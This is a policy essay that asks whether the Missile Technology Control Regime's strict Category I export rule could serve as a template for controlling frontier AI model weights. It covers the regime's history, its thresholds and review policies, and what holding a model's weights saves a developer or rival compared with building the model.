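# The Missile Technology Control Regime's Category I Rule as a Template for Controlling Frontier AI Model Weights

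## The missile regime, export licences and model weights

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to limit the spread of long-range rockets, drones and the means of making them. Category I of its control list covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, the factories that make them, major subsystems such as rocket stages, and related software and know-how. Members refuse almost every request to export a complete rocket or drone in this category, and they have agreed never to export the factories. Category II covers less sensitive items, mostly parts, materials and equipment, and members judge those exports case by case.

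Some AI models now raise a similar worry. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without help from the company that made it. The question is whether governments should treat the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) the way missile suppliers treat a complete rocket, and block their export except in rare cases. The United States has already tried twice to restrict models. It put the weights of advanced models under export control in January 2025 and dropped the rule that May, and in June 2026 it sent one company a letter requiring licences for its two best models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*).

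### Licences and how officials decide on them

Cremean (2026) describes US export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods across borders. The same regulations cover software, source code and unpublished technical data, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, so emailing a design to a foreign customer can also be an export. An export licence is the government's permission for such a transfer, usually of a particular item to a particular recipient.

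A licence requirement means only that the exporter must apply. How officials treat the application depends on their review policy. If they presume approval, they grant the licence unless something about the sale worries them. If they review case by case, they weigh the buyer, the item and the stated use without presuming either answer. If they presume denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception.

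According to the MTCR, its members require a licence for every item on its list, whether Category I or Category II. They apply a "strong presumption of denial" to Category I exports, whatever their purpose. They have more discretion over Category II exports, but the presumption of denial also applies to any item if officials judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

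A government can change its review policy without changing the licence requirement. In September 2025 the US State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). American drone makers still need a licence, but they are much more likely to get one.

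The phrase "export controls on AI models" covers nearly opposite policies. A licence requirement with a presumption of approval is mostly paperwork, and it gives the government a record of who is buying what. The same requirement is close to a ban if the presumption is denial, as it would be under a Category I rule for model weights.

### Where the missile regime came from

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States helped India, Brazil and Pakistan with space programmes and sounding rockets, which carry instruments into the upper atmosphere. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that argues for loosening the regime, traces how American attitudes changed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Between 1978 and 1980 South Korea, Taiwan and Libya carried out missile tests. Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and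 India launched its own space rocket in 1980. Taiwan's missile allegedly drew on American technology that came through Israel, an early sign that missiles sold to friendly countries might be passed on to others.

American officials considered either helping only countries that promised to keep their rockets peaceful or agreeing with other suppliers on what nobody would sell. The first option depended on buyers keeping space rockets separate from missiles, which they could not or would not do. So on 30 November 1982 the Reagan administration issued directive NSDD-70, which made it American policy to hinder the spread of foreign missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Exceptions for allies needed the president's special approval.

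Talks followed with the other G7 countries: Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. CSIS dates their start to 1982, while *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes secret negotiations from 1983. The seven governments had settled the outline by 1985 and announced the regime with little publicity on 16 April 1987. In 1992 the members widened its purpose beyond nuclear weapons to include chemical and biological weapons.

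The reasoning behind the strict category goes back to a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983. According to Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, which CSIS excerpts, the group suggested banning exports of complete missiles, complete plants for making them, and possibly major subsystems. A country that wanted missiles would then have to assemble them from smaller pieces, which the group thought would be hard. The strict rule makes sense because a finished rocket spares the buyer years of difficult work. If a model's finished weights spare their holder a comparable amount of work, the same argument could justify a strict rule for them.

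### A political promise carried out through national law

The MTCR consists of two documents. The short Guidelines set out the principles that members follow when they decide on an export, and the Annex is a long technical list of the items they control. The regime is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It has no secretariat (France handles the correspondence) and no inspectors, and nobody is responsible for checking that members comply.

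Only the members' national laws have legal force. A Japanese company that wants to sell a rocket engine abroad, for example, applies to the Japanese government, which alone makes the decision. Members do try to keep one another from profiting from each other's restraint. CSIS describes a no-undercut rule under which a member does not approve a sale that another member has already refused. The regime's own text is softer, and under it members are asked only to consult each other before they consider such a sale.

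Membership has grown from the original seven countries to 35, but India, in 2016, is the only country to have joined since Bulgaria in 2004. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, which follow the Guidelines without being members. The Congressional Research Service notes that China, which is not a member either, agreed in 1992 to follow the Guidelines. All decisions require consensus, including those to admit a new member or change the Annex. Brockmann and colleagues observe that consensus has been harder to reach since February 2022 because both Russia and Ukraine are members.

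### Control by component, and its two tests

Category I is unusual because, for most dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), governments list parts, software and know-how by technical specification and judge each on its own. The shared list for most of these items comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, another voluntary regime, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how the Arrangement's members meet in Vienna every year, agree on the lists by consensus and then apply them in their own ways.

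Software and know-how can have their own entries, but more often they are controlled because of their connection to a listed item. A background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains the two tests. Software is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of the listed item. Technology, here meaning the specific information needed to develop, make or use a product, is controlled if it is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list.

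If the listed item is a missile guidance set, the code that runs it passes the first test. A calibration method passes the second if the set would miss its listed accuracy without it. The word processor the engineers used to write up the method passes neither, even though they used it every day.

Under these tests, a general-purpose AI model looks much like the word processor. According to SIPRI, basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they mostly fail the "required" test, even when a finished model built with them would be controlled. The same reasoning seems to extend to a finished general-purpose model, because its developer trained it to draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, and did not design it for any guidance set. The model may well help an engineer who is working on a guidance set, but the test requires more than that. A narrow model that an arms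 manufacturer trains on its own labelled data is different, because the data show its purpose. National authorities also differ in how strictly they read both tests, so an exporter may get different answers in different countries.

A modest model for recognising tanks may need a licence, while a general-purpose model that can find critical security flaws could escape control under the ordinary tests because it can do so much else. Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found such flaws in every major operating system and browser. Governments cannot easily rely on existing lists to cover general-purpose models, but they can list the weights themselves, as the American rule of January 2025 did. They can also use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items headed for a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme.

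Writing a new entry is hard too. Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, judged that early list-based controls on AI were likely to fail in most situations. There were discouraging precedents. Wassenaar members agreed in 2013 to control software for breaking into computers, but when the US government proposed rules to implement this, industry opposed them so strongly that the government withdrew them and returned to Wassenaar to negotiate a narrower version, which it got in 2017. MTCR members failed in 2014 to agree on controls for 3D-printing equipment. The 2020 argument rested partly on the military uses of AI being unclear, which is difficult to maintain after a state-sponsored group used a commercial AI agent against some thirty organisations in 2025, a campaign that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. It is still hard to draft an entry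 that covers what is dangerous and nothing else.

### Weights, published or kept

To train a model, a developer runs a great deal of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs come out right. Those numbers are the weights. SIPRI calls them, in effect, the model's knowledge. They are separate from the chips that did the computing, the data, the training code and the engineers, all of which a developer needs to make a model and most of which nobody needs merely to run one. (Running a large model still takes a lot of chips.)

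In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the weights for download and anyone with enough computing power can run it independently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Customers get hosted access to these closed-weight models, which means they send requests over the network to the provider's computers and receive only the answers.

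A provider can immediately cut off a customer who uses a hosted model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Publication also changes the legal position, because software in the public domain is generally exempt from export control.

Foreign users can still draw on a model's capabilities when its weights stay at home, though. An article in Just Security argues that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can get a hosted model to write code for missile guidance. Export law has had trouble with this kind of access because it developed around transfers of identifiable items from one party to another. Woodward and Rogoyski write that until June 2026, foreign use of American software over a network had not generally counted as an export. Handing over weights is much closer to the transfers the law was built around, and to the sale of a rocket, because the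 recipient ends up with the item itself.

### Earlier comparisons

People who draw lessons for AI from weapons control usually look to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. A RAND report examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not missiles. The MTCR is mentioned mostly in lists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions it in a footnote among comparable regimes and takes its precedents from nuclear governance. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) names it as one of four export control regimes that need restructuring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and expects large AI models to have a serious place in whatever follows. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply Category I clause by clause to model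 weights.

Writers who do compare AI with missiles or centrifuges tend to stress how poorly the comparison fits. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasts digital models with the missiles and aircraft that regimes like the MTCR limit, and with reactors, fuel and centrifuges, which are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders. A July 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus objects that a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that open weights have more in common with encryption than with centrifuges, and proposes controlling the hardware instead.

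The objection is correct about files, and it may well be decisive for weights that are already public. It is weaker when a company still holds its weights and wants permission to install them in a data centre abroad. A government can identify and locate that company, which has a good deal to lose, and can refuse it permission much as it would refuse a rocket maker.

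## What Category I covers and how strictly

Category I consists of Items 1 and 2 of the MTCR's Annex, which take up about six of its 82 pages. Items 3 to 20 make up Category II. One paragraph of the Guidelines mostly determines how strictly members treat each item. To write the same rule for model weights, a government would need its own version of both texts.

### The items on the list

Item 1 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete delivery systems, which are rockets (ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets) and unmanned aircraft (cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones) that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The entry covers civilian machines as well as weapons, so a research rocket with that range and payload is in Category I alongside a nuclear missile.

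Item 2 covers the major subsystems that could go into an Item 1 system: rocket stages, re-entry vehicles (which protect a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere), large rocket motors and engines, guidance sets, mechanisms that steer a rocket by redirecting its thrust, and mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Some of these have their own thresholds. A solid-fuel motor counts if its total impulse (its thrust added up over the whole burn) reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds. A guidance set counts if its typical miss is no more than 3.33% of the range (for example, 10 km at a range of 300 km). Members may treat a few subsystems, such as a guidance set designed for crewed aircraft, as Category II if their purpose is less worrying and end-use statements and quantity limits cover the sale.

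Category I also covers the facilities that produce the hardware, the software that runs those facilities, the software that makes a rocket's subsystems work together, and the technology for developing, making or using any of these. All materials, including special steels, propellants and composites, are in Category II.

A production facility is equipment and software "integrated into installations" for developing or making the item. The U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) Annex Handbook* (2017), a guide for people who apply the list, gives examples such as jigs that hold a rocket's parts in line during assembly and moulds and dies for one particular component. Under the Annex, equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function, so a general machine tool does not count even if it can make missile parts. Item 2 also lists individual pieces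 of production equipment, so a jig for one rocket stage is in Category I. However, as the Guidelines are worded, the outright ban applies only to whole facilities.

The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, although they can also deliver nuclear weapons. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), a Reagan administration official defended this when the regime was announced by arguing that missiles were faster and gave less warning, and that similar controls were not feasible for an aircraft market that had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. So the founders defined their strictest category partly by what they could still control. The argument about markets is a problem for anyone who wants a similar rule for AI, which already has more than a billion users.

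### From outright ban to case-by-case review

The MTCR Guidelines treat exports with different degrees of restraint:

| What the exporter wants to send | How members treat it |
|---|---|
| A production facility for Category I items | They never authorise it, "until further notice" |
| Any other Category I item | They presume denial "regardless of their purpose" and approve only "on rare occasions" |
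| A Category II item | They decide case by case |
| Any listed item, or any missile, that officials judge the buyer intends for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | They presume denial |
| An unlisted item that may be intended for that use | They require a licence once officials have informed the exporter |

According to the MTCR, the ban on exporting factories is the regime's only absolute prohibition. CSIS explains that the ban exists because a factory can turn a customer into a new supplier. The Guidelines still impose the ban "until further notice," which means the members could lift it by agreement.

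For the rest of Category I, the presumption of denial applies to transfers "regardless of their purpose". With most export licences, a company can help its case by showing that the buyer is a weather service or a university, but a Category I application starts from a refusal however innocent the buyer is. The MTCR calls this presumption "unconditional", though it is still only a presumption. Under the Guidelines, members consider every transfer case by case, including those in Category I, and the decision is left to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

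When officials judge a Category II item, they weigh:

- concerns about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons;
- what the buyer's country can do with missiles and space rockets, and what it wants to do;
- how much the item would help someone develop a delivery system;
- the stated end use and the promises that come with it;
- any relevant international agreements;
- the risk that terrorists could get hold of the item.

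The two categories are meant to work together. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that a buyer could acquire American missile technology "component by component" through ordinary commercial licences, as Bowen recounts. Category II slows buyers who turn to this route when they cannot get a finished missile.

Under controls based on intended use, an exporter who knows that an unlisted item is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction must also notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The *Missile Technology FAQs*, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published before 2013, include two cases that show how far these controls extend. In one, officials refused a licence for a machine tool that was not on the missile list, because the sale would have materially helped a missile programme. In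 the other, a company wanted to sell a gear-making machine to a tank and cannon factory in China. The intended-use controls did not apply, because they do not cover conventional arms, but the company still had to check whether the factory did any missile, nuclear, chemical or biological work.

These controls work only when somebody knows or suspects a particular use. The seller of a general-purpose AI model usually doesn't know or suspect one, and the buyer may not have decided on one. Category I avoids this problem because officials can apply it based on the item's capabilities.

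### What an exception requires

Under the MTCR Guidelines, a government can approve a Category I export only if it meets two conditions. It must obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government, not just a promise from the buyer, and it must itself take responsibility for "all steps necessary" to ensure the item is used only for its stated purpose. The Guidelines do not allow the export of factories for Category I items, even if both conditions are met.

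In the undertakings, the buyer's government promises to use the item only for the stated purpose. It also promises not to modify or replicate the item, or pass on the item, any replicas or any "derivatives", without the supplier government's consent. For model weights, the equivalent would be a promise not to retrain the model, copy the file or hand over another model made from it without that consent.

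Governments also collect assurances for Category II items that could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. Under the Guidelines, these assurances need only be "appropriate." The supplier's government has to answer for what happens afterwards only with Category I items. If the buyer uses a rocket for some other purpose, the supplier's government has broken its own commitment, which is a good reason to approve very few sales.

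The best-known exports of complete missiles between members are those of American submarine-launched missiles to the United Kingdom. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, calls the Trident II sale a "glaring exception" to the members' practice of not exporting ballistic missiles. It isn't much of a precedent for new customers, however, because, as CSIS notes, the regime let members continue missile and space cooperation that already rested on treaties, such as the transfers of Polaris and Trident missiles to Britain.

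### Clauses that widen the rule

A system that contains a Category I item becomes Category I itself, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". For example, members treat a rocket too weak to meet the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds as Category I if it uses a motor from Item 2, because the buyer could take the motor out and use it in something else. The exception also does not apply if the buyer could copy the part, even if it is impossible to take out in one piece.

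This clause would cover a very wide range of products if a government applied it to AI. A hospital system or factory robot that came with a frontier model's weights would fall under the strictest rule unless the manufacturer could prevent the customer from extracting or copying the weights. The clause would not cover products that relied on hosted access, because they would contain no weights.

MTCR members scrutinise design and production technology as closely as the equipment it relates to, as far as their national laws allow. The regime counts training and consulting as technology, along with blueprints, formulae and algorithms, so an engineer who teaches a foreign team to build a rocket stage may need a licence even if nothing physical crosses a border. The treatment of plans for a Category I factory is less clear. The Guidelines' sentence on the outright ban mentions only production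 facilities, but if the plans deserve as much control as the factory, members should refuse to export them too.

A licence for any listed item also covers the minimum technology and software, but no source code, that the same buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it. The supplier can later send corrections for defects as long as they do not otherwise improve the item's performance. The item's design, or an upgrade to it, would need another licence. Developers often replace their AI models with better ones, and under a similar rule each improved version would need a new licensing decision.

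The presumption of denial applies to fellow members too. The Guidelines cover transfers to "any destination" outside the exporting government's control, and the MTCR confirms that they do not distinguish between members and non-members. Joining gives a country no right to the other members' technology. Applying Category I unchanged to model weights would therefore make it about as hard for an American company to install its weights in Britain or Japan as in a country that Washington distrusts. This equal treatment is a considerable drawback, and it is the part of the missile rule that CSIS most wants to change.

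### When another member has already refused

These restrictions would achieve little if a customer refused by one supplier could buy from another. The no-undercut rule against such sales developed alongside the Guidelines, which themselves provide only for members to exchange relevant information "as necessary and appropriate".

According to BIS, when the United States denies a licence on national security or foreign policy grounds, it notifies the other members, which have agreed to consult the United States before they approve an export of the same or similar items to the same end user. For instance, if the United States denied a licence to export gyroscopes to a firm, and the firm then approached an Italian supplier, the Italian government would have to consult the United States before granting a licence.

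Italy could still approve the sale after that conversation, because BIS, like the MTCR, describes only a duty to consult, not the firmer rule in the CSIS account. The duty also does not cover refusals of unlisted items under the intended-use controls, although BIS says many countries take those refusals into account anyway.

For AI models, even a duty to consult would require other countries to have their own export controls on weights. A US refusal to license an export would have little effect on a government that does not require a licence for the same export.

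### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

Speier wrote *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), a first-hand account of the negotiations, shortly after leaving the Defense Department, where he worked on missile nonproliferation. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, cautions in the foreword that the account reflects Speier's perspective, including a dislike of the State Department. That slant probably matters little here, because the two numbers came from the Defense Department's working group of June 1983.

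The group wanted to define a "nuclear-capable" missile, according to the passage from Speier that CSIS reprints. A member of the nuclear nonproliferation staff at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to produce would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group relied on this estimate and chose a payload of 500 kg, close to the bottom of the range.

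The regime's members set the range threshold by looking at Korea, the most compact region to which they expected such missiles to spread. A military planner there would want to keep the missiles well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

Other writers explain the distance differently. Bowen thinks the founders had mainly the Middle East in mind, while Wolfsthal writes that they modelled the parameters on the Scud-B, a widely exported Soviet missile with a range of about 300 km. Speier's version is more convincing because he was closely involved and gives the group's reasoning. The accounts can easily be reconciled, though, since a limit that did not cover the Scud would have been of little use.

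The working group's third criterion was accuracy. A missile met it if half its shots landed within 10 km of the target, since a larger miss would significantly reduce the damage from a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city. Today's definition of a complete rocket omits accuracy, but the entry for guidance sets still uses the 10 km figure, expressed as 3.33% of a 300 km range.

The group set both thresholds by starting from a particular harm, a crude nuclear weapon hitting a city in a neighbouring country, and working backwards to the least capable rocket that could cause it. In doing so, it relied on rough estimates and some judgement. A threshold for AI models would not have to be perfect either, but the people setting it would need to decide what they were trying to prevent before they picked a number.

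### Trading payload for range

The MTCR has governments take account of the trade-off between range and payload when deciding whether a rocket falls under Category I, because a rocket can fly further if it carries less. If governments relied on advertised figures, a manufacturer could escape Category I by quoting a heavy payload and a range just below 300 km.

Take a missile that its maker advertises at 280 km with a payload of 700 kg. For a short flight like this, the range grows roughly with the square of the missile's speed when its fuel runs out, so stretching 280 km to 300 km takes only about 3.5% more speed. To see whether a lighter payload would provide it, suppose that the missile has 3,800 kg of fuel and 1,500 kg of structure, and that its exhaust leaves at 2,300 metres per second. These numbers are invented but plausible. The standard rocket equation is:

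speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

With 700 kg on board, the missile weighs 6,000 kg at launch and 2,200 kg at the end of the burn, which would give it a speed of about 2,308 metres per second without gravity or air resistance. A range of 280 km requires about 1,657 metres per second, so gravity and air resistance reduce the speed by around 650 metres per second.

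With a 500 kg payload, the missile's launch mass falls to 5,800 kg and its burnout mass to 2,000 kg, so the speed gained rises to about 2,449 metres per second. If the losses stay the same, about 1,799 metres per second remain, enough for a range of roughly 330 km. The missile therefore belongs in Category I, even though its advertised range is below the 300 km limit.

The United States and China argued for years about whether China's M-11 missile exceeded the Category I cutoff. Wolfsthal reports that the M-11 had a range of 280 km with a payload of 800 kg. Beijing maintained that this put it below the cutoff. Washington replied that the missile would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload, and in August 1993 it imposed sanctions over the sale of M-11 components to Pakistan.

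In October 1994 China accepted the American principle of "inherent capability". The State Department's *Joint U.S.-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that a missile counts if it can generate enough energy to deliver 500 kg to 300 km, whatever combination of range and payload its maker has demonstrated or advertised. China promised not to export any such ground-to-ground missile, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions. But according to Wolfsthal, Chinese officials never admitted that the M-11 was covered, and some American officials worried privately that this would cause trouble later.

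The Annex also excludes operational restrictions and the reach of the data link from the range calculation. Officials work out the range from the rocket's design, assuming full tanks and the trajectory that gives the longest range, so a buyer's promise to fly a missile no further than 250 km does not change its category.

A similar principle would make sense for AI models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo this with further training. Officials who followed the missile rule would measure what a model can do without its safeguards, much as they assess what a rocket can do regardless of how its operator promises to use it.

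### Complete missiles outside Category I

Item 19, in Category II, covers complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. A missile that can carry at most 400 kg to 300 km is as complete and ready to fire as one that can carry 600 kg, but members judge its export case by case unless they think the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction. They can also license the export of its production facilities, because those are in Category II too.

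The U.S. government's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a guide to the Annex, explains that these lighter systems are on the list because they are suited to delivering chemical and biological weapons, which have no substantial minimum weight. Members did not lower the Category I threshold in response. They kept the strictest rule for rockets that could carry a crude nuclear bomb, and for the lighter systems they relied on closer review and the presumption against buyers with bad intentions.

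The trade-off between range and payload applies here too, so a small advertised payload does not guarantee the milder treatment. A missile advertised at 600 km with 300 kg is in Category I if it could also carry 500 kg to 300 km. A rocket that cannot reach 300 km with any payload is not listed as a complete system. A drone is listed whatever its range if it can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol and can fly either by itself or beyond the operator's sight.

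The missile rule applies its strictest treatment to a complete system only if the system can also do a specified amount of harm. A complete but less capable system gets an ordinary review. Showing that a frontier model's weights are a finished product would therefore not be enough to justify the strictest treatment. A government that copied the rule for AI would have to say which capabilities put a model in the strict category, and many complete models would fall outside it.

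## Whether a frontier model is a complete system

The case for putting model weights in Category I depends on their resembling a finished rocket more than a rocket part. It has five steps:

1. Members treat complete rockets strictly because a complete rocket spares the buyer the hard work of putting one together.
2. Weights spare their holder the training run, which is the costliest step in making a model.
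3. Weights are therefore more like a complete rocket than like a component.
4. Some models give their holder a capability for mass harm.
5. Governments should therefore presume denial when a company asks to export the weights of those models.

The claims about completeness mostly survive, with some repairs. The claim about mass harm is harder to establish, and it matters more.

### What a finished missile spares the buyer

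In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, looked at what a country needs to build its own missiles. According to OTA's *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems*, standard textbooks explain the engineering behind basic missile design, and the hard part is making the pieces work together as a usable weapon.

OTA gives rough staffing figures, adapted from a Stanford study. Designing a first missile similar to the Scud takes only 5 to 10 experienced specialists. But a country that starts with rudimentary industry needs 300 to 600 experienced people to design, develop and produce one. Thorough flight testing takes about 100 people and up to a dozen launches. Written specifications don't replace this experience, and a veteran missile designer told OTA that the work always involves some "art".

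A country that buys the finished missile can skip nearly all of this. OTA counted six countries that had imported ballistic missiles but had virtually no ability to develop or make them. Saudi Arabia, which had no missile industry, bought 30 to 50 Chinese missiles in 1988 and could then reach the entire Middle East.

A country can also use a finished missile to build a more capable one. Iraq took sections from the tanks of some Scuds and spliced them into others, turning three missiles into two with a longer range. The modified version flew about 600 km, twice as far as the original, although OTA doubted that Iraq could have made even a Scud entirely by itself.

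### What the weights spare their holder

The final training run is the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models they never released.

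Three companies are a small sample, and Denain and Wu had to estimate much of the training cost. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one family of models. Still, none of the three spent close to half its research computing on final runs.

This correction strengthens the argument for strict control. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only around $500 million of it on final training runs. Someone who obtained the weights would also benefit from the experiments behind them. They would save on salaries too, which made up 29–49% of development costs in an older study by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

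However, the developer's spending overstates what the weights are worth to someone else. As Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns which ideas worked can reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The weights save their holder only what it would otherwise spend to get an equally good model. That amount shrinks as methods spread, and it is close to nothing if a comparable model is free to download.

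The holder also doesn't learn how to make the next model. OTA noted that taking apart a solid-fuel missile reveals little about how its makers put it together. Weights are similar, because they contain the result of training but not the data or the record of failed experiments. A country that acquired them would be in roughly Saudi Arabia's position, with a powerful finished product but no industry that could make one.

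### What it takes to run them

Weights are useless without a computer that can hold them in fast memory. A model with one trillion weights takes up about 1 TB at one byte per weight, or 0.5 TB if compressed to half a byte per weight. Manufacturers commonly sell AI chips (GPUs) in servers of eight. The table shows how much memory would be left over after loading the weights onto three such servers, using the capacities listed by the chipmaker NVIDIA. It includes the open-weight model Kimi K3, whose compressed files came to 1.56 TB when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them.

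| Eight-GPU server | Memory | Left after a 1 TB model | Left after a 0.5 TB model | Left after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 | 1.4 TB | 0.4 TB | 0.9 TB | Does not fit |
| HGX B300 | 2.1 TB | 1.1 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.5 TB |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 2.3 TB | 1.3 TB | 1.8 TB | 0.7 TB |

The server needs some of the leftover memory to keep track of the text it is processing, so having little left over limits how many people can use the model at once. A trillion-weight model fits on any of these machines. Moonshot AI says the smallest practical set-up for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model of about that size with compressed weights, is eight H200s, an older chip. Kimi K3 needs two B200 servers and, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), barely fits on one B300 machine.

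None of this requires a large or conspicuous building. According to NVIDIA, a complete Rubin server uses about 24 kW. Ten electric kettles use roughly the same amount.

The holder can rent the server instead of buying it. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median price of renting one of the newest GPUs at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. Eight would cost about $44 an hour, or $382,000 for a year of continuous use. That median includes some cheaper chips, so a B200 server may well cost more. Z.ai, which is not the industry's biggest spender, paid $216 million for research computing in the year that Denain and Wu examined, more than 500 times as much. Hyperstack offers 32 older H100s, enough to run Kimi K3, for $64 an hour.

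The hardware can be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage in 2026, when the rent for an H100 rose by 40%. The United States also restricts exports of AI chips to China and some other countries. But a shortage mostly raises the price, and Chinese companies that can train a model as large as Kimi K3 plainly have the computers to run one. A small country under sanctions would have more trouble, though it might need only one or two servers. The hardware barrier also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models small enough for a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier.

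The software for running a model is free, at least for published models. vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests, supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. A user with the right server could start the model with a single command. To make this possible, the vLLM team had redesigned part of the program's memory system around Kimi K3's unusual structure, and Moonshot had published some of its own code.

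Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would not get this help. They would also have to steal the developer's software or work out how the numbers fit together, which a skilled team could perhaps do but an amateur probably couldn't. The stolen file would therefore be a less complete system than the one a licensed customer gets, since the developer would install everything for the customer.

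The holder would also need people to keep the servers running and connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a system for running code. These skills are common in the software industry, so a country with a few hundred competent programmers could find the staff much more easily than a few hundred missile engineers.

### Completeness and the strict category

Model weights cannot do anything on their own, but they are closer to a complete rocket than to a rocket stage. Members treat a rocket as complete even though it needs a launcher, a crew and a warhead. A buyer who has the weights but no server can usually rent one by the hour, whereas a buyer who is missing a rocket stage has to ask for a second Category I item, which suppliers will probably also refuse.

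Whether a frontier model is a complete system has limited bearing on the argument, because Category I includes rocket stages and leaves out the lighter complete missiles of Item 19. An item gets the strict treatment when it supplies something hard to replace and contributes to a delivery system above a certain capability.

An advocate of strict control could therefore drop the claim that weights are a complete system and argue only that they are the hardest part to replace. That claim is easier to defend, but it still depends on showing that the model can help someone do harm on the scale that worried the MTCR's founders.

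### Evidence that models could cause mass harm

Computer attacks are the most natural place to look for a complete system, since an attacker can carry them out entirely with software. A model that can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and run that code over a network needs little else. There is already good evidence that models can do much of this, including the flaws that Anthropic's preview model found and the 2025 campaign that a state-sponsored group ran with a commercial AI agent.

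But neither of these is mass harm. To turn a flaw into a disaster, an attacker has to reach a system that matters, such as the controls of a power grid, before its owners fix the problem, and the owners can use a similar model to look for flaws. An attack on several hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but the number of deaths would depend heavily on how well the victims had prepared, and the harm is difficult to compare with that of a nuclear explosion in a city.

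Biological weapons could cause harm on that scale. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human experts. Writing in December 2025, they judged that frontier models probably did not yet have critical weaponisation skills, but that this could soon change. Models have improved so much since then that it would be unwise to assume they still lack those skills.

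Companies test for these abilities in several ways. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, evaluators ask the model short questions about biological weapons, hold long conversations with it to see whether it would make an attacker more skilful, and set multi-step tasks in which it must design a sequence and draft a matching laboratory protocol. They may ask it to engineer a harmless organism as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They also record how easily someone can get around the safeguards.

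A model can do well on all of these without anyone making anything. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, carry out delicate laboratory work and notice when it had gone wrong. OTA remarked that documents do not replace experience in building missiles, and the same is probably true of much of this work. Unlike a document, a model can answer follow-up questions, so it may replace some of the experience, but it can't do the laboratory work itself.

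Suppliers can also refuse to help. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests. An international group of researchers found weaknesses in that screening that AI could exploit, then helped repair them. Their work shows that AI can weaken a physical barrier, and that people can strengthen one without restricting the model.

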